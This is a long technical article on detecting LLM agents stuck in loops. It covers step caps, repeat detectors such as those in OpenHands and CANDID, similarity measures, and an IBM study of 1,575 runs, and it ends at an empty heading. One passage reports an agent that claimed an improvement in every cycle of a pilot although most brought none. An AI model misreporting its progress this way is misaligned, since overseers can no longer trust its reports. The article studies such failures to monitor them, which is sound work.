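# Detecting stuck LLM agents from repeated attempts and confidence trends

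## What a stuck agent is and which signals might reveal it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the results. These agents write software, search the web and operate desktop programs, often for dozens or hundreds of steps without supervision. Some stop making progress long before they finish and keep trying much the same thing after it fails. Stuck-run detection tries to catch this during the run. It can use the similarity of successive attempts and the trend of the model's confidence.

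### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. One pass through the loop is a step, and all the steps on one task make up a run. According to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model does the reasoning while the harness runs the tools, manages the memory and logs every step.

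In an invented example of the loop going wrong, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test that checks the total on an invoice.

1. The model asks to run the test. The harness returns "expected 107.00, got 100.00".
2. The model opens the file invoice.py and finds the line that adds tax.
3. It changes the tax rate and, in step 4, reruns the test: "expected 107.00, got 100.00".
4. It rewrites the rounding (step 5) and reruns the test (step 6), with the same result.
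5. It moves the tax calculation into a new function (step 7) and reruns the test (step 8), with the same result again.

The test imports an older installed copy of the program, so no edit to invoice.py can affect it. The agent could discover this with one command that prints the location of the imported file, but it keeps editing. By step 12 it has made five attempts of two steps each.

Each new prompt normally contains the whole of the previous one, so it includes everything the agent needs to notice that it is stuck. When the history grows too long, however, Codex replaces it with a summary, which may omit details of what has already failed.

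### Stuck, slow, exploring or given up

A run is stuck when the agent keeps repeating a failed approach without making progress or gaining new information. The invoice run fits this definition, although no single step marks the point where it became stuck. The agent could still learn something from the second identical error (perhaps that its edits have no effect), but almost nothing from the fifth.

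Published definitions of a stuck agent differ. The prompt that labels runs in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it enters an error loop or makes no meaningful progress for several steps. The second condition would include an agent that spends ten steps reading unfamiliar code before changing anything. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) more narrowly defines a step loop as a group of consecutive steps that "repeats the same action or intent without advancing the task". Formally, it compares the *k* steps before some point in the run with the *k* steps after it, and checks whether the later block repeats the earlier one. The definition needs the word "intent" to cover the invoice run, where no two edits are identical. But even this definition doesn't account for information gained during the repeated steps. An engineer who opens eight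 log files in a row repeats an intent and advances nothing until the eighth file shows the fault.

A slow run takes many steps but still makes progress. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer-use tasks in which other agents supply conflicting information. GPT-6 Astra passed more tasks than any other model, though it took a median of 27 steps where the reference solutions took 10. A rule that treated long runs as stuck would have stopped the best-performing model. Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from the extra steps, since it was the only model not limited to 20.

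Other runs fail while the agent is still exploring. *DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks with known shortest solutions and allows the agent 1.5 times that many steps. Of 99 failed runs, 95 used up the budget, yet duplicate and invalid accesses made up only 7.6% of their charged steps. These agents were mostly looking at new things, perhaps to distinguish similar candidates, though the benchmark does not separate reasonable exploration from avoidable exploration. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that in half of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 zero-score runs on *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, the model kept researching and never wrote the document it had been asked for. Such a run fails without being stuck, and there is no reason for a repetition detector to flag it.

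An agent that gives up ends the run itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes between runs ended by a coding agent and runs ended by the harness. The agent may declare the task complete or hand it to a person, while the harness cuts off runs that use up their budget or keep producing text without acting. Giving up can be the right decision, such as when a required package will not install.

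The difference is clear in a joint exercise by government AI institutes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two unnamed models cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. Model F abandoned about 40% of the runs it failed, usually long before it used up its allowance of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. On Cybench, the harder of the two puzzle sets, Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failures. One of Model E's transcripts shows both kinds of failure. The agent announces that it is giving up, but the call has no effect, and on the next turn it repeats the announcement word for word.

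### Why a step limit is not enough

The usual safeguard is a cap on the number of steps, and some cap is necessary. Roitman suggests 50 as an example. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever and found 68 such failures in 47 projects, all on paths without a strong bound. In one, the program prompts the model for a plan, fails to parse the reply and prompts it again, with no limit on retries.

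But a cap limits the number of steps regardless of what they produce. With a limit of 100, the invoice agent can waste another 88 steps after step 12. Raising the limit makes this worse. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the cap on a web-search agent from 50 to 300 steps. The median length of successful runs hardly changed, while the median length of failed runs rose almost exactly with the cap, because most failed runs continued until the harness stopped them. In *Odysseys*, 100 steps of Claude Opus 4.6 took about half an hour and $2.50.

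Lowering the step limit cuts off runs that are going well. Claude Opus 4.6 hit the 100-step limit on 39% of the *Odysseys* tasks, and Jang and colleagues describe its runs as often productive but incomplete. When they doubled the limit, the share of tasks it completed in full rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Qwen 3.5, a weaker model, did not improve with the same change.

That result does not hold in every setting. *DeskCraft* (2026) gave the model Kimi-K2.6 up to 300 steps on professional desktop work. The model's success rate doubled from 17.0% at 25 steps to 34.3% at 100, then rose only to 35.7% by step 181, and no more tasks succeeded after step 200. Model E in the government exercise gained almost nothing when its token limit rose from 2.5 million to 5 million.

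The right step cap also depends on the model and its settings. Under the 20-step cap in *CLASHarness*, Claude Opus 5 hit the cap on 0.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.2%, both at high reasoning effort. With a 40-step cap, Gemini 3.5 Flash still hit it on 44.1% of tasks, partly because it repeated commands. At low effort with the 20-step cap, it hit the cap on only 38.7% of tasks and passed more than four times as many as at high effort with the same cap. No single cap could suit all of these cases, so a cap works as a last resort behind a check on what the steps contain.

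### Two signals and the intuition behind them

Similar attempts suggest that the agent is not using feedback, because an agent that learns from a failed action should change its next action in some way that matters. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers a reason why this often doesn't happen. In its puzzle, the agent has to move the joints of a mechanical lockbox in the right order. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the agent observes the same state as before and has no new information to prompt a different choice. Success rates were lower where more trials contained a repeated sequence of at least three actions (a correlation of −0.69). However, a condition that makes the puzzle harder could produce both the loops and the failures, which weakens this evidence.

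A stuck agent may vary its attempts while repeating the same basic approach. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which changes what the tools do partway through a task, Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a search function that had stopped working. It tried different search patterns and gave a new explanation for each empty result, such as that the file name might have a numeric suffix. Checking for identical commands would miss much of this repetition, but comparing the stated reasons might catch it. Which runs look stuck therefore depends on what is compared as well as how. In the government exercise, consecutive passages of reasoning were nearly the same in 55.3% of Model E's runs, but the model issued the same call three or more times in a row in only 28.9%. Model F showed the reverse pattern, with near-identical reasoning in 3.6% of runs and repeated calls in 12.4%.

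A drop in confidence after a failed attempt suggests that the model has registered the failure. Confidence that stays high or rises while attempts keep failing suggests that the model is fixed on one idea. A harness can estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or by asking the model.

Both readings have problems. An agent can notice that it is failing and still stay stuck. In the simulated world of *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), an agent kept falling off a platform. At round 81 it remarked on this, adjusted its path and fell again, and at round 100 it was still looking for a way that worked. A model's account of its own progress also may not vary at all. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent try to improve a piece of work over 54 cycles. It claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of them brought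 no gain or a decline, so its claims could not be used to tell good cycles from bad ones. This was a small pilot, and a claim of improvement is cruder than a stated probability, but the result is a reason to test self-reports before relying on them.

### The basic measures

Building a detector from either signal requires a few standard measures. The first five in the table describe a run, and the last three describe how well a detector performs.

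| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A list of numbers representing a text, built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together | "Run the test" becomes (3, 4) and "execute the test" becomes (4, 3); real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more |
| Cosine similarity | The dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths; 1 means the same direction | For (3, 4) and (4, 3): 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
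| Jaccard word overlap | Distinct words that two texts share, divided by all distinct words in either | "Change the tax rate" and "change the rounding rule" share 2 of 6 words: 0.33 |
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens: −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits | Two tokens at 50% each give 1 bit; 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits, a more confident choice |
| Verbal confidence | The probability of success that the model states when asked | 80% at step 4 and 35% at step 12: a fall of 45 points |
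| Precision | The share of alarms that are correct | 20 alarms, 15 of them on stuck runs: 0.75 |
| Recall | The share of stuck runs that set off an alarm | 30 stuck runs, 15 of them caught: 0.50 |
| AUROC | The chance that a detector scores a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one; 0.5 is guessing | Failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, successful runs 0.6 and 0.2: the failed run ranks higher in 3 of 4 pairs, so 0.75 |

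In the Jaccard example, both phrases come from the invoice run and belong to the same failing approach, yet their word overlap is low. Embeddings are meant to capture similarity despite differences in wording, but they sometimes place two texts close together because they share a topic.

Precision depends heavily on how common stuck runs are. Suppose the detector in the table monitored 100 runs, caught 15 of the 30 that were stuck, and raised 5 false alarms on the other 70. If only 30 runs in 1,000 were stuck, the same detection and false-alarm rates would still catch 15 but produce about 69 false alarms, and precision would drop from 0.75 to about 0.18. AUROC does not change with the proportion of stuck runs, and it needs no alarm threshold. However, it sorts runs by whether they failed rather than whether they were stuck. It would therefore include every failure in *DetourBench*, though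 most of those agents were still looking at new material when their budget ran out.

### Hard tasks also look like this

In a hypothetical second invoice run, the agent edits the file and runs the tests five times. Nine tests fail at first, then six, then four, then two, then none. Its actions are almost identical to those of the stuck run, and a well-calibrated model would have been unsure of itself for most of the run. The difference is that the test results kept changing, whereas they never did in the stuck run.

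In the government exercise, Seah and colleagues had a language model scan transcripts for repetitive actions, fixation on one approach and wavering between approaches. It flagged all three much more often on hard tasks (those with an average pass rate below one half). Hard tasks may get agents stuck, or they may require more repetition and doubt from any agent, including one that is about to succeed. The scan cannot distinguish these explanations, and it produces both false positives and false negatives. Internet access failures also turned up in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. An agent that retries a dead download is repeating itself uselessly, but the broken connection is part of what made the task hard.

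In any collection of runs that mixes easy and hard tasks, most failures come from the hard ones, so a detector that had learned only to recognise hard tasks could still get a high AUROC. Comparing runs of the same task would expose this flaw.

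## Detecting exact repeats of actions and states

In the simplest case, a stuck agent calls a tool, gets a result and makes the same call again. A harness can detect this with a few lines of code and no second model, because it already logs every call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers added such a check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. Their earlier safeguards, a cap on steps and a counter of consecutive reads, triggered much later and did not distinguish a repeated call from a new call to the same tool.

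### Fingerprints and windows

The check has four parts.

1. The harness joins the tool's name and arguments into one text and computes its hash, a short string that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts.
2. It adds the hash to a list of the 20 most recent calls and drops the oldest.
3. It counts how often the new hash appears in the list.
4. It raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. In this agent the check catches loops within three repetitions.

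The list, or window, lets the rule count repeats that have other calls between them. In the invoice run described earlier, the agent runs the same test at steps 1, 4 and 6 and edits the file in between, so a rule with a threshold of three would fire at step 6. A rule that requires consecutive repeats would never fire on this run. But the windowed rule would also fire at the third test of the productive invoice run, even though the number of failing tests had already dropped from nine to four.

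Comparing results as well as calls separates these two runs. *DeLoop* (2026) gives each step *t* a signature (κ(*a*), *o*), where *a* is the tool call, *o* is the result and κ removes differences in formatting. A step is a repeat if its signature matches that of any earlier step, so a repeated call with a new result does not count. In one example, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B must count clusters of servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches three times without marking anything and gets the same coordinates each time, so two of the three searches are repeats.

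This rule has no window and needs only one match. It would flag the stuck invoice run at step 4, when the test fails the same way after the first edit. *DeLoop* treats a repeat as a step that adds no new information, which is true of the server search because nothing had changed between the calls. But an unchanged result after an edit does add information, because it suggests that the edit had no effect. A detector that stops runs therefore needs more than one match, or a record of what the agent changed in between.

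### The OpenHands detector

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, turns on a stuck detector by default. The detector checks the history since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | When the detector fires |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 identical action-result pairs |
| Same action, errors | 3 repeats of an action that ends in an error |
| Monologue | 3 messages in a row from the agent, with no user input or real progress |
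| Alternation | Two different action-result pairs that take turns for 6 cycles |
| Context-window errors | Repeated errors because the history no longer fits in the model's input |

The guide demonstrates the first pattern by asking an agent to list the files in a directory five times in a row. The detector fires after the fourth identical pair. Strictly speaking, this is a false alarm, since the user asked for the repetition, but the rule has no access to the purpose of a call.

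When checking for repeats, the detector ignores event IDs, timestamps and usage statistics, which differ at every step and would prevent any match. It compares errors by their messages, results by their content and tool, and actions by their tool name, content and thought (the reasoning the model writes alongside the call). If an agent runs the same command four times but explains it differently each time, the actions would therefore not match.

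In a 2025 copy of the OpenHands source code, the program reports a loop if the last four actions are identical and the last four results are identical. For errors it needs only the last three. To detect alternation, it checks the last six actions and results. The first, third and fifth must match, and so must the second, fourth and sixth. This amounts to three rounds of a two-step pattern, fewer than the six cycles in the current guide. The monologue rule in this version requires three identical messages with no result between them.

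The 2025 code also loosens some comparisons. It treats two command results as equal if the command and exit code (the number a program returns to indicate success or failure) match, even if the output differs. This lets it detect a loop even when process numbers change, but it also ignores useful output. A test program usually returns the same exit code whether nine tests fail or four, so those two results would count as identical. For one type of file edit, the code ignores the model's reasoning and compares only the first three lines.

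None of these patterns fits the stuck invoice run. Its last four actions are an edit, a test, another edit and another test. The two tests are identical but the edits differ, so the run contains neither four identical pairs nor a strict alternation.

The thresholds come from experience rather than an experiment. In a discussion of a change proposed by the contributor CLFutureX (2025), the maintainer enyst explained that the project wrote each rule after meeting that kind of loop in practice, and called the numbers approximations. Without the detector, an agent repeating one command could continue until it reached the default limit of 500 iterations given in *On Conversation Update*, a page of OpenHands' programming reference. The reference also lists "stuck" as a separate status from "error" and "finished", which lets an operator count stuck runs.

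### Reminding the agent before stopping it

The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a repeating agent a chance to recover. It counts consecutive calls with the same tool name and byte-identical arguments. At five calls, it adds a reminder to the model's input, once per streak. The reminder is to read the error and try a different command if the calls are failing, or to move on because "you already have this result" if they are succeeding. The harness ends the run at eight identical failing calls. Refusals by its permission system do not count as failures.

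Any change in the arguments ends the streak. An agent reading a long file in parts calls the same tool repeatedly but passes a later starting line (offset) each time, so it never triggers the rule. Byte-for-byte matching therefore needs no special case for this kind of productive repetition.

The same strictness makes the rule easy to escape. An agent that alternates between two failing commands ends its streak at every step and could continue to the harness's limit of 300 steps. An agent that repeats a successful call could also reach that limit, because only failing calls can end the run. Unlike the OpenHands rule for identical pairs, the five-call rule does not require the results to match. If an agent checks a running job five times and gets a new status each time, the reminder that it already has the result is wrong.

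Fan and colleagues kept this detector the same in all 176 experimental settings so that it would not affect their comparisons of other parts of the harness. Their results therefore cannot show whether five and eight are good thresholds or whether the reminder helps.

### Screen regions and short cycles

Byte-identical matching works poorly for agents that operate a graphical interface. These agents click on screen coordinates, and two clicks on one button may land a few pixels apart. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, built a detector for small computer-use models that run on local hardware. It compares each proposed action with the last five and flags it in any of these cases:

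- **Same screen region.** At least two recent actions have the same type and a target within 80 pixels. A proposed click at (400, 300) matches an earlier click at (430, 320).
- **Scrolling or waiting.** At least two recent actions are of the same type as the proposed scroll or wait.
- **Same text or keys.** The exact string or key combination appears at least twice already. One agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty.
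- **Same reply.** The model's previous two replies are identical and a recent action has the same type as the proposed one.
- **Short cycle.** The sequence ends in a repeated pattern of two to four actions, such as click, scroll, click, scroll. For this test the detector looks back over at least eight actions and treats clicks in the same region as equal.

Typed text must match exactly to count as a repeat, because entering three different names in three fields is not a loop. The region rule can mistake different clicks for repeats, since three different toolbar buttons may lie within 80 pixels of each other. Scrolling through a long document would also trigger a false alarm.

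Lee and Choi accept these false alarms because the rules are only a first filter. When a rule fires, the system prompts the same local model to judge whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. The model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, but not the rule's evidence, which might bias its answer. The system starts recovery if the model reports a loop or recommends a change of strategy, and otherwise carries out the proposed action.

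This second check can use information that the rules lack, such as whether each scroll brought new text onto the screen. But it depends on the model's judgment, and Lee and Choi note that local agents often cannot judge their own progress, so they did not rely on the model alone. They also could not score the model's individual decisions, because OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks they used, does not label which steps belong to a loop.

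Lee and Choi did test the detector's settings. With Qwen3-VL-8B, which used only the loop-recovery part of the system, success rose from 32.8% to 34.8% when the rules required three similar actions. Requiring only two reduced it to 33.0%, probably because the system interrupted useful repetition. Requiring four or five made almost no difference. A tolerance of zero pixels gave the highest average of all, 36.9%. They attribute such differences to random variation between runs, but their results give no reason to prefer the looser 80-pixel tolerance.

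With the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, recovery began on 26.6% of all steps. It began at least once in 192 tasks, of which only 34 (about 18%) succeeded, compared with 38.8% of all tasks. Lee and Choi point out that these tasks were also difficult, so some might have failed without any loop.

### Returning to an earlier state

Another approach tracks the state of the environment, such as the position of a piece on a board or the page on a screen. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents behave, treats each run as a path between states. A cycle is a stretch of the path that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. An action that changes nothing, such as walking into a wall, is a cycle of one step.

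A single cycle can be part of normal exploration, such as when an agent backs out of a dead end in a maze. *TIDE* therefore defines a loop as a cycle that repeats the one immediately before it, with the same states and actions. The Loop Ratio is the number of actions in loops divided by the total number of actions in the run.

Take a run that passes through the states A-B-A-B-A-C, using the same action each time it moves from A to B and the same action each time it moves back. It contains five actions:

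1. The first two actions go from A to B and back to A. This is a cycle, but the agent may have learned something from it, so neither action counts.
2. The next two actions go from A to B and back again. They repeat the previous cycle exactly, so both count as redundant.
3. The last action leads to the new state C and does not count.

The Loop Ratio is 2 / 5 = 0.4.

The paper's pseudocode gives a different answer. It counts a cycle as a repeat only if it starts at the step where the last detected cycle ended. Between the two A-B-A cycles, however, it also detects the overlapping cycle B-A-B and updates the recorded step. The second A-B-A then doesn't start at the recorded step, so the run scores 0. As written, the pseudocode can count only repeated actions that leave the state unchanged. If the program behind the published figures works the same way, those figures understate how much the agents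 loop.

Any such measure also needs a test for whether two states are the same. For text environments, *TIDE* requires the text to match exactly. For graphical interfaces, it computes an embedding of each screenshot and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity reaches 0.999. A small but important change, such as a ticked box, might leave the similarity above that threshold and go undetected. The stuck invoice run would have a Loop Ratio of 0, because every edit puts the file in a new state.

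### How often agents loop

*TIDE* measured the Loop Ratio of 17 models in five text environments, including BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (avoiding holes on a grid), AlfWorld (simulated household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | WebShop | AlfWorld | Sudoku | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.5 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 51.0 |
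| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 1.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro (range) | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0 |

The DeepSeek and Gemini models, which *TIDE* groups as the largest, hardly looped. Among the smaller models, size did not reliably predict looping. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model looped far less than the 4-billion-parameter one in BlocksWorld and WebShop, but slightly more in FrozenLake. The environment matters as much as the model. Phi-4-reasoning's looping stayed at or below 5.2% in four environments but reached 35.7% in WebShop. A threshold tuned on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

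Graphical interfaces produced much more looping. *TIDE* used existing logs to calculate a ratio of 44.8% on Android tasks for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for computer use. The far larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B still reached 32.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was only 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks. The looser test for identical screens could explain part of the difference from the text environments. Many of the looping actions on OSWorld were clicks, which suggests agents kept trying to hit a control and missing it.

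The OSWorld logs also show how looping relates to success. *TIDE* scores agents from 0 to 100 on how many tasks they solve and how early. UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gap was small, 9.0 against 6.9. The two groups of runs cover different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect harder tasks in the looping group. (*TIDE* also associates loops with confident action choices.)

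*TIDE* does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The near-zero ratios are consistent with enyst's late-2025 remark in the CLFutureX discussion that the best models hardly got stuck any more. But agents still repeated exact calls in *CLASHarness* and the government exercise.

### What exact rules miss

Exact matching misses some repeats that are easy to catch. A model may write the arguments {"path": "invoice.py", "limit": 50} in one call and {"limit": 50, "path": "invoice.py"} in the next. The calls do the same thing, but their bytes and hashes differ. *AgentLoop* (2026), a control system for agents that use tools, puts the arguments into a standard form and sorts them before comparing. This does not help with order inside a single argument, so a shell command with two options swapped is still a different string.

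Values that change with every call cause a similar problem. If the model includes the current time in every call, no two calls match. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has a feature called *doom loop detection* that lets developers specify which arguments matter for each tool. For a shell tool, these might be the command and the working directory. Developers have to know in advance which fields are irrelevant.

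Rules that expect one action at a time can miss repetition when a model requests several actions in one reply. Suppose a model requests calls A, B and C together, receives the results and requests the same three again. The history is then A, B, C, A, B, C. No call occurs four times in a row and no two calls alternate, so the OpenHands rules for identical pairs and alternation would not fire however long this continued. CLFutureX proposed grouping the calls by model reply and checking whether the same actions and results recur over four replies, or the same actions and errors over three. The maintainer enyst agreed that the detector ignored this case but could not recall a report of it happening, and asked for a log. The project had not merged the change by early December 2025.

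Counting every call separately can also produce false alarms. A model that sends five identical requests in one reply has wasted four of them, but it has not ignored any feedback, because it has received no results yet. OpenRouter counts these five calls as one and adds to the streak only when the model repeats the call after receiving the result. Calls to other tools in between do not reset the streak, but a call to the same tool with different inputs does. OpenRouter's rule therefore catches an agent that alternates between failing calls to two different tools, which the rule used by Fan and colleagues misses. It still misses an agent that alternates between two commands sent through one shell tool.

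Repeated searches are harder to detect when the agent rewords its query. An agent may search for "invoice tax error", then "wrong tax on invoice", then "invoice total missing tax", and get the same useless pages each time. The queries have the same intent but different wording, so standardising their format cannot make them match. Leaving the query out of the comparison would make them match, but it would also count searches on unrelated subjects as repeats. Comparing only the results would detect the repetition if the searches returned identical lists of pages, but would miss it if one page changed.

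## Detecting the same approach in different words

An agent that rewords a failed search, or edits another line of the wrong file, never triggers an exact-match rule. Catching this kind of repetition requires measuring how similar two attempts are. The detector's designer has to choose which part of an attempt to compare, which earlier attempts to compare it with, how to measure similarity, and how much similarity should raise an alarm.

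### Which part of an attempt to compare

In the stuck invoice run, the edits share little text, but the test result is the same each time. The agent's reasoning would probably vary less than the edits but more than the test result. It would give a new diagnosis before each edit but always place the fault in the same file. A summary of each attempt, such as "edited invoice.py, reran the test, same failure", would hardly change.

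Researchers have tried all of these options. Seah and colleagues compare the reasoning that a model writes before its actions. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) joins the reasoning and action of each step into one text. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, compares outputs. The step-loop test in *Diagnosing with Insights* uses the most information: the role, purpose, action, reasoning summary and tool outcome of every step.

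Comparing actions alone misses the invoice edits. Comparing results alone would catch that run, but many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so unrelated actions can have identical results. Comparing reasoning alone can wrongly flag an agent that repeats its plan word for word while working through the steps.

An attempt may also take several steps, so a method has to determine which steps to compare. *Diagnosing with Insights* matches its blocks of steps position by position. With blocks of two, it would compare edit with edit and test with test in the invoice run. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) instead uses a model to count actions that repeat the meaning of the action immediately before them, even in different words. The invoice run would score zero on that count because a test follows every edit.

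### Word overlap, embeddings and model judges

The measures that need the least computation, such as Jaccard overlap, count shared words. ROUGE-L, developed for scoring summaries, also takes word order into account. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is usually 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

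Two of the reworded searches, "invoice tax error" and "wrong tax on invoice", share two of five distinct words, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.40. The shared words come in opposite orders, so *L* is only 1 and ROUGE-L is 2 / 7, or 0.29. Both scores are low even though the queries have the same purpose.

An embedding model would probably place these queries much closer together, but it would probably also place them near a query about invoice tax in another country, which could be a useful new direction. The steps of a run tend to be about one subject, so even productive steps can have high cosine similarity. A language model used as a judge can in principle separate the topic from the approach, but it requires an extra model call and its errors are harder to predict.

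Seah and colleagues counted an agent's reasoning as stagnant when the Jaccard overlap between the words in consecutive passages exceeded 75%. Two passages with the same number of distinct words must share more than about 86% of them to meet this threshold, so the rule catches near-copies but misses most paraphrases. By this rule, reasoning stagnated in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. Exact repeats occurred in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

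Seah and colleagues concluded that Model E repeats its actions because it repeats its thoughts, whereas in Model F a run of identical calls often comes just before the agent gives up. The transcripts they quote fit this. But Model E tended to solve more of the puzzles than Model F, so its 55.3% can't be read as the share of runs that failed because the agent was stuck. Some of the repetition may have used extra tokens without causing failure.

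More variety did not help Model E either. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages by about 142% but lowered its average score by about 39%. A detector that treats variety as a sign that an agent is doing well would have rated the high-temperature runs as better, even though they scored lower.

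### Which earlier attempts to compare

Comparing each step only with the one before it is simple, but it misses an agent that alternates between two failing ideas. Cao and colleagues compare each step with all earlier steps and keep the highest similarity:

*S*ᵢ = max over *j* < *i* of sim(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the reasoning and action at step *i*, and sim is either ROUGE-L or the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The score detects a return to an idea from ten steps ago. It also tends to rise as a run gets longer, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, because step 10 has nine earlier steps to resemble and step 2 has only one. A fixed threshold would therefore raise more alarms late in a run. Comparing each step with only the previous five or ten would limit this effect.

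The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs. George and colleagues compare only operations started by the same parent operation. If ten parents each started ten operations, that would leave 450 pairs. However, this method misses repeats under different parents.

### The IBM study of 1,575 runs

George and colleagues tested whether they could use similarity to find wasteful repetition in a working application. They built a stock-market assistant in which a supervisor agent directs a search agent and a stock agent, with web search and Yahoo Finance as tools. They wrote 525 user prompts about share prices, comparisons, analysis, forecasts, news and trends, and ran each with three system prompts (poor, good and strict). They sorted the resulting 1,575 runs under six labels.

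| Label | When it applies | Bad cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Error cycle | The run hits the framework's recursion limit | Yes |
| Silent cycle | The agent keeps regenerating information it already has, with identical outputs | Yes |
| Error | The run has an error and produces no output | No |
| Intermediate error | The agent recovers from an error and gives the correct output | No |
| Redundant step | The agent takes an unnecessary step although it has the data | No |
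| Productive | The agent reaches the expected answer efficiently | No |

Only 57 runs, or 3.6%, contained a bad cycle. A silent cycle is close to a stuck run as defined earlier, and it produces no error message. An error cycle is easier to find, because any run that hits the recursion limit counts as one. George and colleagues do not say how many of the 57 were of each type, so their results do not show how well any method detects silent cycles. Runs with a redundant step count as healthy, so flagging one is a false alarm even though the agent wasted a step.

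They compared four methods:

1. The graph method counts how often one operation starts another. It flags a run if any count exceeds μ + *m*σ, where μ is the average count in that run, σ is the standard deviation and *m* is a setting.
2. The call-stack method puts the operations in order of time and counts how often each sequence of three or more recurs. It flags a run if any count exceeds μ + *k*σ.
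3. The similarity method embeds the output of each operation. It flags a run if two outputs under the same parent have a cosine similarity above a threshold.
4. The hybrid applies the call-stack method first, then checks the runs it flags for similar outputs.

The first two methods look for counts that are unusual within the run. Suppose four links in a graph have counts of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so with *m* = 1.4 the threshold is 4.4. The count of 5 exceeds it, and the graph method flags the run. If all four counts are 5, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0, so nothing exceeds the threshold. The graph method can therefore miss an agent that repeats everything equally often.

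The table gives the best result for each method. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The counts for the call-stack and hybrid methods follow from their published precision and recall.

| Method | Bad cycles caught (of 57) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Call stack | 50 | about 115 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
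| Similarity | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Similarity alone caught the most bad cycles, but five of every six alarms were false. It worked much better in the hybrid, as a second check on runs that the call-stack method had flagged. The call-stack method and the hybrid used the same setting for repeated sequences (*k* = 0.5), so the difference between them comes from the similarity check, which removed about three-quarters of the false alarms and lost only one bad cycle. The hybrid also took less computation than similarity alone, because it compared outputs only in the flagged runs.

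The abstract makes the gain look larger than it is by comparing the hybrid's F1 of 0.72 with 0.08 for structural methods. The 0.08 is the graph method's score. The call-stack method is also structural and scored 0.45, so it is the fairer comparison.

All four scores are also probably optimistic. George and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best ones on the same 1,575 runs, without holding back any runs to check them. With only 57 bad cycles, a few unusual runs can shift the best threshold, and the hybrid had two thresholds to fit. They also tested only one application. The results are good evidence for combining the two kinds of check, but not for using the hybrid's similarity threshold of 0.83 in another agent.

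### Why stock prices caused false alarms

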